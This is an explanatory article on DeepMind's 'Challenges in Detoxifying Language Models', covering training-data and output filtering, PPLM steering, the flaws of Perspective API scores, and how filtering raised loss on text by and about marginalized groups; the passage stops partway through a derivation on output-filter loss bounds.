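# DeepMind's "Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models" and the costs of toxicity filtering

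## How DeepMind made a language model less toxic

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a study from the AI company DeepMind by Welbl, Glaese and eight colleagues, examines what happens when developers use a toxicity classifier to clean up a language model. It appeared in November 2021 in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to a large conference on natural language processing. The researchers found that a few simple methods, combined, brought automatic toxicity scores almost to zero, and human raters also saw less toxicity. But most of the outputs that still scored high were false alarms, and filtering the training data made the models worse at modelling text, especially text by and about marginalized groups.

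### Toxic text, Perspective scores and loss

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a text. To write, it draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model so that the text in its corpus becomes more probable. The measure of success is the loss, the average negative log probability per token:

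$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens of the text, and a lower loss is better. A model that gives each actual token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, while a model that gives each one a probability of one tenth has a loss of 2.30.

This formula doesn't distinguish decent text from vile text, so if the corpus contains insults, a model lowers its loss by learning to predict them. Web corpora do contain insults, and counting them requires software because no team can read hundreds of millions of pages.

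For years the usual tool for measuring toxicity automatically was Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, trained on online comments. It scores a text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. DeepMind adopted that definition. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool. Researchers used it to filter training data in 29 of those papers and to evaluate language models in 61. The service's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

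Researchers disagree about what a toxicity score means. Welbl and colleagues treat it as a calibrated probability, so a text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily nastier. Hartmann and colleagues agree that the score doesn't measure severity, but deny that it is calibrated to anything in the real world, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of texts that was half toxic and half not. With that even split, a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 that the text is toxic. If one web text in a hundred were toxic, the same evidence would give odds of 7 to 297, or a probability of about 2%.

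With that caution, the scores do show that the problem starts in the training data. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 4.3% of the documents used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, scored 0.5 or more. It also found that GPT-2 produced toxic text without a prompt. Among 100 short texts generated this way, the most toxic had an expected score of 0.65.

### The standard model and the three interventions

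DeepMind started with a 1.4-billion-parameter Transformer-XL network, which the paper calls the standard model. It was small even for 2021 (GPT-3, from the year before, had 175 billion parameters), and it simply continued text, with no training in following or refusing instructions. All the results below are for models of this kind. Training the standard model took about five days on 128 of Google's TPU cores, and it had a final loss of 2.40 on held-out text.

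The training corpus was C4, which *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes as a cleaned-up April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. C4 holds 365 million documents. Its makers had already removed every page containing any word from a list of obscenities and slurs, about 30 million documents in all, so even DeepMind's "unfiltered" model learned from filtered text. Only 0.6% of C4 documents, or around two million, scored 0.5 or more on Perspective.

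**Training-set filtering.** The first intervention removes documents before training begins. Gehman and colleagues had tried something milder: they took a finished GPT-2 and trained it further on about 150,000 very clean documents. Toxicity fell but stayed substantial, and they wondered whether a model can ever fully forget what it has learned. DeepMind avoided the question by never showing the model the text at all. The team scored the documents in C4 with Perspective, deleted those above a threshold, and trained a new model from scratch on the remainder. They did this three times:

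| Name of model | Deletes documents scoring above | Documents kept | Share of C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| train-filter@0.2 | 0.2 | 311 million | 85% |
| train-filter@0.1 | 0.1 | 209 million | 57% |
| train-filter@0.05 | 0.05 | 78 million | 22% |

These thresholds are very strict. Welbl and colleagues note that 0.7 to 0.9 is the advisable range for moderating content, and that their lower thresholds exclude documents whose classification is uncertain. They also note that Jigsaw's work on reducing bias in Perspective concentrated on high scores, so a filter set this low may not benefit from it. At 0.05 the filter deleted about 287 million documents, over 99% of which scored below 0.5, the study's own threshold for counting a text as toxic.

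According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of any input, a limit missing from its documentation. The average C4 document has more than 400 words. If the limit already applied in 2021 and DeepMind submitted documents whole, the filter kept or deleted most of them based only on their opening lines.

The second intervention, **test-time filtering**, screens the model's output without changing the model. The model generates a continuation, and a second classifier scores its toxicity. If the score is below 0.01, the system returns that continuation. Otherwise the model tries again, up to a total of four attempts, a limit set to save computation. If none scores below 0.01, the system returns the one with the lowest score, so it can still return a toxic continuation when all four are toxic.

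For this step, DeepMind trained its own classifier instead of using Perspective, because it would also use Perspective to score the results. The team fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language-understanding model, on Civil Comments, a collection of human-labelled online comments. The training target for each comment was the fraction of annotators who had called it toxic. The classifier reached 96.8% accuracy on held-out comments.

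The training-set filter had no such separation. DeepMind chose Perspective for it because Perspective came closest to the target of the automatic evaluation. Hartmann and colleagues object in general to using one tool both to filter the data and to grade the model, because the grading repeats the filter's mistakes and cannot expose them. Suppose Perspective overrates the toxicity of harmless sentences that mention gay people. The filter removes such sentences, the model writes fewer of them, and its toxicity score improves even though the removed sentences weren't toxic.

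**Steering with PPLM.** The third intervention acts while the model is writing. It comes from Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*; Sumanth Dathathri was later one of the DeepMind authors. The aim is to sample text $x$ that has some attribute $a$, here "not toxic", without retraining anything. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$$

so an ordinary language model, which supplies $p(x)$, and a small classifier, which supplies $p(a \mid x)$, are enough in principle.

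PPLM works token by token and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A transformer stores internal values for all the text so far and uses them to predict the next token. PPLM first runs the model forward, and a linear classifier estimates the text's toxicity from the model's internal representations. It then uses the gradient to find which changes to the stored values would lower the predicted toxicity, and moves them a small step in that direction. DeepMind repeated this update 15 times for each token. Finally, the model recomputes its probabilities from the altered values and samples the next token.

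If PPLM steers the text too strongly, it produces nonsense that the classifier rates as non-toxic. To keep the text fluent, PPLM penalizes KL divergence, a measure of how far the altered probabilities have drifted from the original ones. It also blends the two sets of probabilities before drawing a token, and DeepMind gave the altered set a weight of 0.9. PPLM is also slow, so DeepMind tested it on a tenth of the prompts. Gehman and colleagues needed 14 seconds per continuation with it, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

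### How the benchmark scores a model

DeepMind measured the effect with the benchmark from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Gehman and colleagues had taken 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective scale, and cut each sentence in half, using the first half as the prompt. About 22,000 prompts are toxic, with a score of at least 0.5, and about 77,000 are not. The model being tested writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores every continuation.

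Expected Maximum Toxicity is the highest toxicity score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Probability of Toxicity is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores above 0.5. For example, if the most toxic continuations for three prompts score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, the Expected Maximum Toxicity is (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.6) / 3, or about 0.63. The Probability of Toxicity is two thirds, because two of the three scores exceed 0.5.

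Both are worst-case measures. A Probability of Toxicity of 0.5 means that half of all prompts produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, not that half of what the model writes is toxic. The score would be about 0.5 if each continuation had an independent 2.7% chance of being toxic.

### The automatic results

The table gives the Probability of Toxicity for the main variants, with toxic prompts, with non-toxic prompts and with no prompt at all.

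| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2020 result) | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| GPT-2 + PPLM (2020 result) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Standard model | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| train-filter@0.2 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| train-filter@0.1 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| train-filter@0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Standard + PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Standard + test-filter | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
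| train-filter@0.05 + test-filter | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All three methods | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With no prompt, the standard model was toxic half as often as GPT-2, which fits its cleaner training data. Given a toxic prompt, the two were about equally toxic. Filtering C4 further reduced toxicity on toxic prompts, and stricter filters mostly reduced it more. The probability of toxicity fell from 0.87 to 0.41 at the strictest setting. Welbl and colleagues take this as confirmation that toxic training text directly affects how toxic a model's output is.

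Screening the outputs of the unmodified standard model did better still, at 0.31, without retraining the model or deleting 78% of the corpus, but it required generating up to four times as much text. Together the two filters reached 0.08. Adding PPLM did not change that figure and lowered the Expected Maximum Toxicity on toxic prompts only from 0.28 to 0.25, so the filters accounted for nearly all of the reduction in toxicity on this benchmark.

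The paper's main comparison is with the best earlier result, GPT-2 steered by PPLM. The Probability of Toxicity fell from 0.49 to 0.08 on toxic prompts, a 6-fold reduction, and from 0.17 to 0.01 on non-toxic prompts, a 17-fold reduction. The 17-fold figure is imprecise because 0.01 is rounded, and the actual reduction could be anywhere between about 11-fold and 35-fold.

The comparison is also not quite like for like. DeepMind copied the earlier numbers from Gehman and colleagues, who had steered a smaller model and, because PPLM is so slow, drawn only 10 continuations per prompt. Fewer continuations mean fewer chances of a toxic one, so if anything this made DeepMind's improvement look smaller than it was. A second problem may have made it look larger. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, found that Jigsaw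 had been retraining Perspective without always telling users. When they rescored the benchmark's prompts in February 2023, the number of toxic ones had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. They warn against comparing new scores with scores copied from older papers, as DeepMind did here. It is unclear how much Perspective had already changed by 2021. The safer comparison is with DeepMind's own standard model, which scored 0.87 on toxic prompts. Detoxification cut that to 0.08, about an 11-fold drop.

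Stopping each continuation after exactly 20 tokens can cut a harmless word down to "ass", which may set off the classifier. It can also leave too little context to judge toxicity. DeepMind therefore repeated the measurements with continuations of up to 100 tokens, trimmed to the last complete sentence. The standard model's score on toxic prompts barely changed, at 0.86, while train-filter@0.05 dropped from 0.41 to 0.24. All three methods together again scored 0.08.

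Scores of 0.00 and 0.01 leave almost no room for improvement, and in DeepMind's summary of the work, Welbl and colleagues suggested that they had reached the limit of what the metric could measure. The scores came from an imperfect classifier intended for forum comments, not machine-written text, and the researchers asked whether differences at this level still meant anything to human readers.

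## Checking automatic toxicity scores against human raters

Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate the toxicity of text from eight versions of the model: the standard model, three trained on filtered text, and four that added test-time filtering, PPLM steering or both.

### How the raters worked

For each model version, the researchers prepared 300 continuations of up to 100 tokens. Detoxified models rarely produce high-scoring text, so a random sample would have contained almost none. The researchers therefore drew 30% of the continuations from those that scored above 0.5 when scored together with their prompts, then weighted the ratings so that the averages reflected each model's ordinary output. They went no higher than 30% to limit how much toxic text the annotators had to read. Even so, 62% of the annotators said at some point that the work affected their well-being more than similar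 tasks without toxic language.

The 49 annotators were contractors on Google's internal labelling platform, and at least three of them rated each text. They saw both the prompt and the continuation but judged only what the continuation added. A continuation that praises a people's folk songs is not toxic, even if the prompt insults that people, but "in nice houses" is toxic when it completes the sentence "Poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses." The team dropped the few "not sure" answers, counted "not toxic" as 0 and "toxic" or "very toxic" as 1, and took the average, so a text that one rater in three found toxic has a human score of 0.33.

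The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, was 0.49 for the standard model and 0.48 overall. Welbl and colleagues call this fair, and similar to earlier studies. They also list the kinds of text that raters found ambiguous:

- sarcasm and satire
- neutral reports of war or crime
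- quotations of toxic text, including quotations by someone who disagrees with it
- slurs that a group has reclaimed for its own use, when the author's identity is unknown
- discriminatory political opinions, and rudeness towards hateful groups such as Nazis
- sexual content, such as an article on sexual health

One continuation described the sound of a motorbike striking and killing a man. Three raters called it non-toxic, two called it toxic and two were unsure. The score of any single text is therefore uncertain, and averages over hundreds of texts are more reliable.

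### Toxicity fell by human judgment too

Those averages support the detoxification methods. Across the eight versions, the average human score fell along with the average Perspective score, a relation that Welbl and colleagues describe as direct and largely monotonic.

The interventions reduced toxicity according to both human raters and Perspective, but Perspective failed to pick out the toxic texts among the few outputs that still scored high. The Next Web's *DeepMind tells Google it has no idea* (2021) wrongly took the gap between human and automatic ratings as proof that the interventions had failed, and reported that the lab did not know how to make AI less toxic.

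### Why most of the remaining alarms were false

Welbl and colleagues looked separately at continuations with Perspective scores above 0.75. As they applied stronger interventions, the average Perspective score of these texts stayed at around 0.85, while the average human score dropped almost to zero, according to the team's summary. After strong filtering, most of the texts that Perspective rated as very likely toxic were not toxic according to human raters.

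Perspective gave high toxicity scores to some harmless text. The paper prints seven examples from the model with both filters, including a description of a Belgian-style ale (0.90) and an advertisement for double bass lessons (0.95). Five of the seven contain a word such as "spiciness", "spiciest" or "spiccato", whose first four letters spell an ethnic slur. Welbl and colleagues don't mention this pattern, but it suggests that Perspective was reacting to fragments of words.

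A classifier doesn't have to get worse for its alarms to become less reliable. It is enough for toxic text to become rare. Take an invented classifier, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If a share $t$ of all texts is toxic, the share of its flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.9\,t}{0.9\,t + 0.01\,(1-t)}$$

Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, of which 100 are toxic. The classifier flags 90 of the toxic texts and 9 of the harmless ones, so 91% of its flags are right. Then suppose detoxification leaves only 2 toxic texts in 1,000. At the same error rates, the classifier flags an average of 1.8 toxic texts and about 10 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its flags are right.

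Test-time filtering probably adds to the problem. DeepMind's own BERT classifier has already screened the outputs of a model with this filter. If Perspective then gives one of them a high score, the two classifiers often disagree about it, and Perspective is more likely to be wrong about such texts than about most others.

The rank correlations between human and automatic scores mostly fit this account, with one large exception. A correlation of 1 would mean that the classifier and the raters ranked the texts in the same order, and 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated.

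| Model | Perspective and people | DeepMind's BERT classifier and people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| train-filter@0.2 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| train-filter@0.1 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| train-filter@0.05 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Standard + test-filter | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Standard + PPLM | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| train-filter@0.05 + test-filter | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| All three methods | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings fell from 0.49 for the unmodified model to 0.30 with the strictest training filter, and to 0.17 when DeepMind added the test-time filter. It returned to 0.49 when PPLM was added as well, so the correlation did not always weaken as detoxification got stronger. Welbl and colleagues offer no explanation. With all three methods combined, however, only 3 of the sampled texts fell in the top band, 0.75 and above, which is far too few to show how well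 Perspective's high scores match human ratings for this version.

Automatic scores also matched human ratings poorly in some cases before any filtering. Among the standard model's highest-scoring texts, the correlation between the two was 0.65 when the prompt was toxic but −0.11 when it was not. After the strictest training filter, these figures were 0.13 and −0.33. Each figure comes from a few dozen texts at most, so the exact values mean little. But detoxification can't have removed the correlation for non-toxic prompts, because it was already missing in the standard model.

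The BERT classifier agreed with human raters better than Perspective did for seven of the eight versions. Part of the gap between automatic scores and human ratings was therefore specific to Perspective, and a team that scored its models with a different classifier might have seen a smaller one.

### Flags on the word "gay"

Many of the flagged texts mentioned a marginalized group. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the standard model's outputs from the benchmark's prompts, but in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. For train-filter@0.05, the share among outputs scoring above 0.5 was 30.2%. The word "muslim" appeared in 3.9% of the standard model's flagged outputs and 11.7% of train-filter@0.05's.

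These are shares of the flagged texts, and the filtered model produced far fewer of those, so "gay" could make up a larger share without appearing more often. The filter probably removed most of the insults and obscenities that Perspective had flagged before, and left texts that Perspective flagged for other reasons. One of these, a travel text recommending a capital city for "a gay and lesbian weekend break", scored 0.80.

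One of the paper's authors read 50 of the flagged continuations and judged 34% toxic, 32% false positives and 34% unclear. This was one person's rough check, but it suggests that at least a third of the flags were justified. It is consistent with the finding that most texts scoring above 0.75 were false positives, because this check used a lower threshold of 0.5.

Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw's own early tests found that Perspective rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic, and that the company published the failure and ran a public competition to fix it.

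### Prompts in African-American English

Dialect can mislead a classifier in a similar way. DeepMind tested this with tweets that a statistical model of demographic language use had classified as African-American English (AAE) or White-Aligned English (WAE). Perspective scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the WAE tweets. DeepMind then used the tweets as prompts and had Perspective and human raters score the continuations.

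| Model | Measure | AAE prompts | WAE prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | Probability of Toxicity (Perspective) | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Standard model | Average human score | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| train-filter@0.05 | Probability of Toxicity (Perspective) | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| train-filter@0.05 | Average human score | 0.02 | 0.04 |

According to Perspective, the models were more toxic after AAE prompts, both before and after filtering, but the human raters saw similar levels for the two dialects. Welbl and colleagues take this as a further sign of the limits of automatic evaluation.

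The comparison is limited because the two scores measure different things. The Probability of Toxicity is the chance that Perspective flags at least one of 25 continuations, while the human score is an average over single texts. If the 25 continuations were independent, 0.72 and 0.59 would mean that Perspective flagged about 5.0% and 3.5% of single continuations. The human study had only 100 texts for each combination of model and dialect, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so it could not have detected a gap of 1.5 percentage points. Its results therefore neither confirm nor refute the difference that Perspective found.

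DeepMind's instructions to raters also left out dialect priming, which means telling raters the likely dialect of a text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues in which raters who learned a tweet's likely dialect became significantly less likely to call it offensive. Welbl and colleagues acknowledge that some of DeepMind's raters may not have known that African-Americans reclaim certain offensive terms and use them safely. They left out the priming because they did not think it safe for a language model, which has no identity, to use reclaimed terms even where members of the group can. They add that this would be the wrong choice for some applications, and a tool that helps people write in their own dialect would seem to be one.

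### What Perspective was measuring

Human ratings were the main safeguard against the circularity of using Perspective both to filter text and to grade the results. They were only partly independent, because DeepMind adapted its rating instructions from Perspective's. Hartmann and colleagues point out that agreement with labels of this kind shows that a classifier follows its annotation scheme, not that the scheme captures toxicity. They also find that the scheme doesn't match Jigsaw's public definition, which requires both rudeness and a likelihood of driving people away, whereas annotators could apply the label if either was present. The shared instructions make the false positives stronger evidence of error, since Perspective's scores conflicted with the judgments of raters using a standard close to its own.

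The human ratings also bear on the dispute over whether Perspective's scores are calibrated, as DeepMind assumed. Gehman and colleagues had defended the scores because Jigsaw adjusted them with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from a classifier's raw outputs to the rates of toxicity in labelled data. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) reports that they believed this allows a score to be read as a level of confidence. However, such a curve is reliable only for texts like those used to fit it. On the standard model's output, higher scores did go with a higher chance that people would call a text toxic. But any calibration Perspective had on forum comments did not carry over to heavily filtered output, where texts with an average score of about 0.85 were almost never toxic to human readers.

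Of two other known faults, the reported limit of 501 characters matters little for the human comparison, because 100 tokens of English seldom run far beyond it. Jigsaw's unannounced retraining matters more. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the benchmark's prompts and the stored outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public leaderboard then less than six months old. One OpenAI model rose 12 places although its outputs had not changed.

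Retraining improved some of Perspective's scores. The toxicity score for a sentence introducing Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" dropped from 0.84 to 0.11. The earlier scores resemble the false positives that DeepMind's raters found, so a later version of Perspective might have raised fewer false alarms on the same outputs, though it's impossible to tell how many fewer from the published results.

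Exact replication was already impossible because Jigsaw never let users call earlier versions of the Perspective API model. Once the service closes on 31 December 2026, researchers won't be able to score new outputs with any version, or apply DeepMind's training filter to another corpus. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will allow comparisons on those texts only. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines. Jigsaw's closure notice offers no direct help with migration. DeepMind's human evaluation is easier to repeat because the paper includes the rating instructions.

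### Language models as judges

No single tool has replaced Perspective. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and so reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but Hartmann and colleagues object that the company can change the underlying model, as Jigsaw did. Open models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let users write their own definition of harmful text, so results depend on how that definition is worded.

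Many researchers now use a general language model to judge toxicity. The test suite *TriEval* (2026) does so because Perspective changes between versions. Whether these models agree with human raters more than Perspective does depends on the task.

Language models do much better on graded ratings. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten of them, with various prompts and rating scales, on 521 AI-written sentences, each rated for toxicity by 15 people on a scale from 1 to 7. The models' average ratings were off by 0.16 points, compared with 0.82 for Perspective and 1.03 for Detoxify, both of which rated the sentences too low. Some of Perspective's error may come from converting its probability scores to a severity scale. The models' ratings also depended on their instructions, and changing the scale alone could move the average by as much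 as 0.93 points.

Language-model judges lose nearly all their advantage over a good classifier on yes-or-no decisions. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language-model judge matched human labels of hate speech for 86.4% of model-written texts. It was as accurate overall as the best specialized detector but raised more false alarms, with 82% of its flags correct compared with the detector's 89%.

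False alarms were far more common in a study of news comments. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million comments. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled 22% of them toxic, compared with 7.6% for the crowd. In a smaller sample, Haiku flagged 65% of the comments the crowd rated toxic and 19% of the others, so only about a fifth of its flags agreed with the crowd. At the same error rates, nearly every flag on a detoxified model's output would be wrong, because toxic text is even rarer there.

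Yue and Vance identified the word "you" as the main trigger. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. All seven language models in the study had this bias to some degree. It may matter less for grading AI systems, because Haiku did not show it in conversations between people and chatbots.

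Language models used to rate toxicity also show the bias against dialect found in earlier tools. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 messages in both standard American English and African-American English, with the same content. Of 19 language models, 18 were more likely to call the African-American English version toxic, and the average gap was 9 percentage points. Because the paired messages differ only in dialect, this is clearer evidence of bias in automatic scoring than DeepMind's test with tweets, where the content of the prompts also varied.

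Yue and Vance prove mathematically that high overall agreement with people does not rule out errors like these. They propose using the language model's scores to choose which texts people should rate, then using the human labels to correct the automatic results. In their data, a thousand human labels were enough to show that Haiku had produced a false trend, in which comments seemed to grow more toxic deeper in a thread. DeepMind used a simpler version of this method in 2021, when it over-sampled the texts that Perspective scored highest for human rating and reweighted the results.

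## Measuring what filtering costs, and for whom

When a classifier wrongly flags a document in a training corpus, the filter deletes it and the model never learns from it. Welbl and colleagues measured how much such deletions hurt the model's performance, first on text in general and then on text by and about particular groups.

### General quality

The team computed each model's loss on held-out C4 documents, grouped by Perspective score, and on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. For comparison, they trained a standard model with 417 million parameters, about a third of the usual size, on unfiltered C4.

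| Text | Standard, 1.4 billion | train-filter@0.2 | train-filter@0.1 | train-filter@0.05 | Standard, 417 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All C4 | 2.37 | 2.42 | 2.48 | 2.66 | 2.62 |
| C4, score below 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.33 | 2.32 | 2.47 | 2.55 |
| C4, score 0.1 to 0.5 | 2.43 | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.80 | 2.68 |
| C4, score 0.5 or more | 2.62 | 3.16 | 3.28 | 3.52 | 2.91 |
| Wikipedia | 2.87 | 2.93 | 2.97 | 3.14 | 3.19 |

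Under the strictest filter, loss rose by 0.17 on the least toxic documents and by 0.90 on the most toxic. Because loss is a logarithm, a rise of 0.17 means the model gives each actual token about 16% less probability on geometric average, and a rise of 0.90 means 59% less. Much of the larger increase is intended, since a model trained on few insults should give them low probability, but the increase on the least toxic documents is a side effect.

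Milder filters had much less of this side effect. The 0.1 filter discarded 43% of the corpus, yet loss on the cleanest documents rose by only 0.02. Loss probably jumps at 0.05 because that filter starts deleting the cleanest documents themselves. About 209 million C4 documents score 0.1 or less, and the 0.05 filter removes 131 million of them.

Welbl and colleagues note that the strictest filter brings the model's loss, on average, to roughly the level of the 417-million-parameter model (2.66 against 2.62). The filtered model was better than the small one on the cleanest documents and on Wikipedia, but far worse on toxic text.

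The model trained with the strictest filter did worse than the small model on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use a whole passage to guess its last word. The standard model got 50.1% right and the small model 41.9%. Filtering lowered the standard model's accuracy to 48.5% with the 0.2 filter, 43.9% with the 0.1 filter and 34.9% with the 0.05 filter. LAMBADA's passages come from novels, and a very strict filter may delete a lot of text that resembles fiction because it describes quarrels and deaths. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

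The paper also does not separate the effect of having less data from the effect of having different data. That would require a model trained on a random 22% of C4, and the researchers do not report one. They trained all versions for the same number of steps and saw no sign of overfitting on the smaller datasets. The 0.1 filter also only slightly worsened performance on clean text, which suggests that losing documents does little harm in itself, at least up to a point. But the results do not show how much of the fall on LAMBADA came from the smaller size of the remaining corpus rather than its content.

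Human raters noticed almost none of this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard model's continuations scored 0.98 for comprehensibility, 0.98 for grammar and 0.92 for consistency with the prompt. With the strictest filter, the scores were 0.97, 0.98 and 0.90. PPLM alone raised consistency to 0.96, though this was probably helped by the team discarding its most repetitive outputs before the rating.

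The ratings and the losses are compatible because they measure different things. Raters judged text the model produced, while loss depends on how well the model predicts text people wrote. A model can write fluently about the subjects it has learned and still be bad at predicting text about other subjects.

### Text about groups and text by groups

To see whose text suffers most, the researchers used the loss gap. For a set of documents $D$,

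$$\text{loss gap}(D) = L_{\text{filtered}}(D) - L_{\text{standard}}(D)$$

They subtract the standard model's loss from the filtered model's because the standard model already handles some kinds of text worse than others. For example, its loss is 5.53 on tweets in African-American English (AAE) and 4.77 on tweets in White-Aligned English (WAE), so it gives the average AAE token less than half the probability of the average WAE token. Without the subtraction, this existing gap would look like an effect of filtering.

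To measure topic coverage, the team used 3,204 Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors and 7,657 about Americans of European, African, Asian and Hispanic descent, all from the BOLD dataset. To measure dialect coverage, they sampled 10,000 of the AAE and WAE tweets whose dialect label had a probability above 0.8.

| Text compared | Standard model's loss | Larger loss gap after filtering |
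|---|---|---|
| Female and male actors | 3.414 and 3.412 | Female actors |
| Hispanic-Americans and European-Americans | 3.46 and 3.68 | Hispanic-Americans |
| AAE and WAE tweets | 5.53 and 4.77 | AAE tweets |

Filtering raised the loss on every kind of text, and stricter filters raised it more. Among the ethnic groups, the increase was largest for Hispanic-Americans, followed by Asian-Americans, African-Americans and European-Americans, according to the team's summary.

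The Hispanic-American result is the most informative because it shows that filtering did more than widen the model's existing weaknesses. Before filtering, the standard model predicted these sentences better than those about any other ethnic group, yet filtering worsened its predictions for them the most. Similarly, the standard model predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, and filtering introduced a difference. Filtering enlarged an existing disadvantage only for dialect. Welbl and colleagues attribute that disadvantage to the scarcity of AAE in C4, where it makes up about 0.07% of documents.

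The classifier is probably the cause. Perspective flagged the AAE tweets nearly twice as often as the WAE tweets and gave them an average score of 0.36, compared with 0.26. A filter based on these scores will tend to delete a larger share of AAE text. The false alarms on identity terms such as "gay" suggest a similar mechanism for text about groups. However, the evidence is indirect, because the paper does not report how many documents by or about each group the filter removed from C4.

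### The same harm in GPT-2

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same harm independently, in a different model and with mostly different methods. They worked with a medium-sized GPT-2 and did not filter its original training data. They tested four ways of detoxifying the finished model:

- further training on non-toxic comments
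- steering with PPLM
- GeDi, which combines the model's probabilities with those of a second, smaller model
- generating ten outputs and returning the least toxic

They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss ($e^L$). They compared non-toxic WAE tweets with AAE versions of the same tweets, and collected 1,000 other non-toxic tweets that mention minority identities. Pairing the tweets improved on DeepMind's test, where the AAE and WAE tweets could also differ in subject.

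PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the non-toxic WAE tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets with identity mentions, which correspond to loss increases of about 0.74 and 1.46. Stronger detoxification made the disparity worse. Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on WAE, and with GeDi at high strength it was almost 400 times as high. Because perplexity is the exponential of loss, the change looks less dramatic in loss, but it is still very large, with the difference growing from about 1.1 to 6.0.

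Unlike DeepMind's raters, the crowdworkers in this study noticed a decline in quality. Xu and colleagues gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and asked three people to compare each detoxified continuation with one from plain GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but raters found the continuations from every method except further training less fluent than plain GPT-2's. Quality was also consistently lower after AAE prompts than after WAE prompts. The largest drop was in how well the continuations stayed on topic, where raters preferred GeDi only half as often after AAE prompts as after WAE prompts. DeepMind's fluency ratings could not have shown this difference between dialects, because they were reported for ordinary web prompts without a breakdown by dialect.

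Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments used by all four methods. Annotators who don't know AAE often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so words for those minorities become correlated with toxicity. A classifier trained on these labels learns to flag the dialect and those words as well as the abuse. Part of the damage probably arose because the detoxification data were comments and the test data were tweets. That difference alone would not explain why the damage was greater for AAE tweets than for WAE tweets with the same content.

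### Why a small loss gap proves little

Output filtering changes which finished texts a user receives but not the model's own probabilities, so Xu and colleagues left this fourth method out of their perplexity results. Welbl and colleagues calculated how much filtering could add to the loss, and showed that even an extremely biased filter can leave the loss almost unchanged.

Suppose that a model generates a text $x$ of $n$ tokens with probability $p(x)$, and that a filter accepts it with probability $c(x)$. If the filter rejects the text, the model tries again. To prevent an endless loop, the filter accepts even the worst text with some small probability $e$. The texts that get through then have the distribution

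$$p_c(x) = \frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the average acceptance probability over everything the model writes. Since $c(x)$ is at least $e$ and $Z$ is at most 1,

$$p_c(x) \ge e\,p(x)$$

Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by $n$ turns this into a statement about loss per token:

$$L_c(x) \le L(x) + \frac{-\ln e}{n}$$

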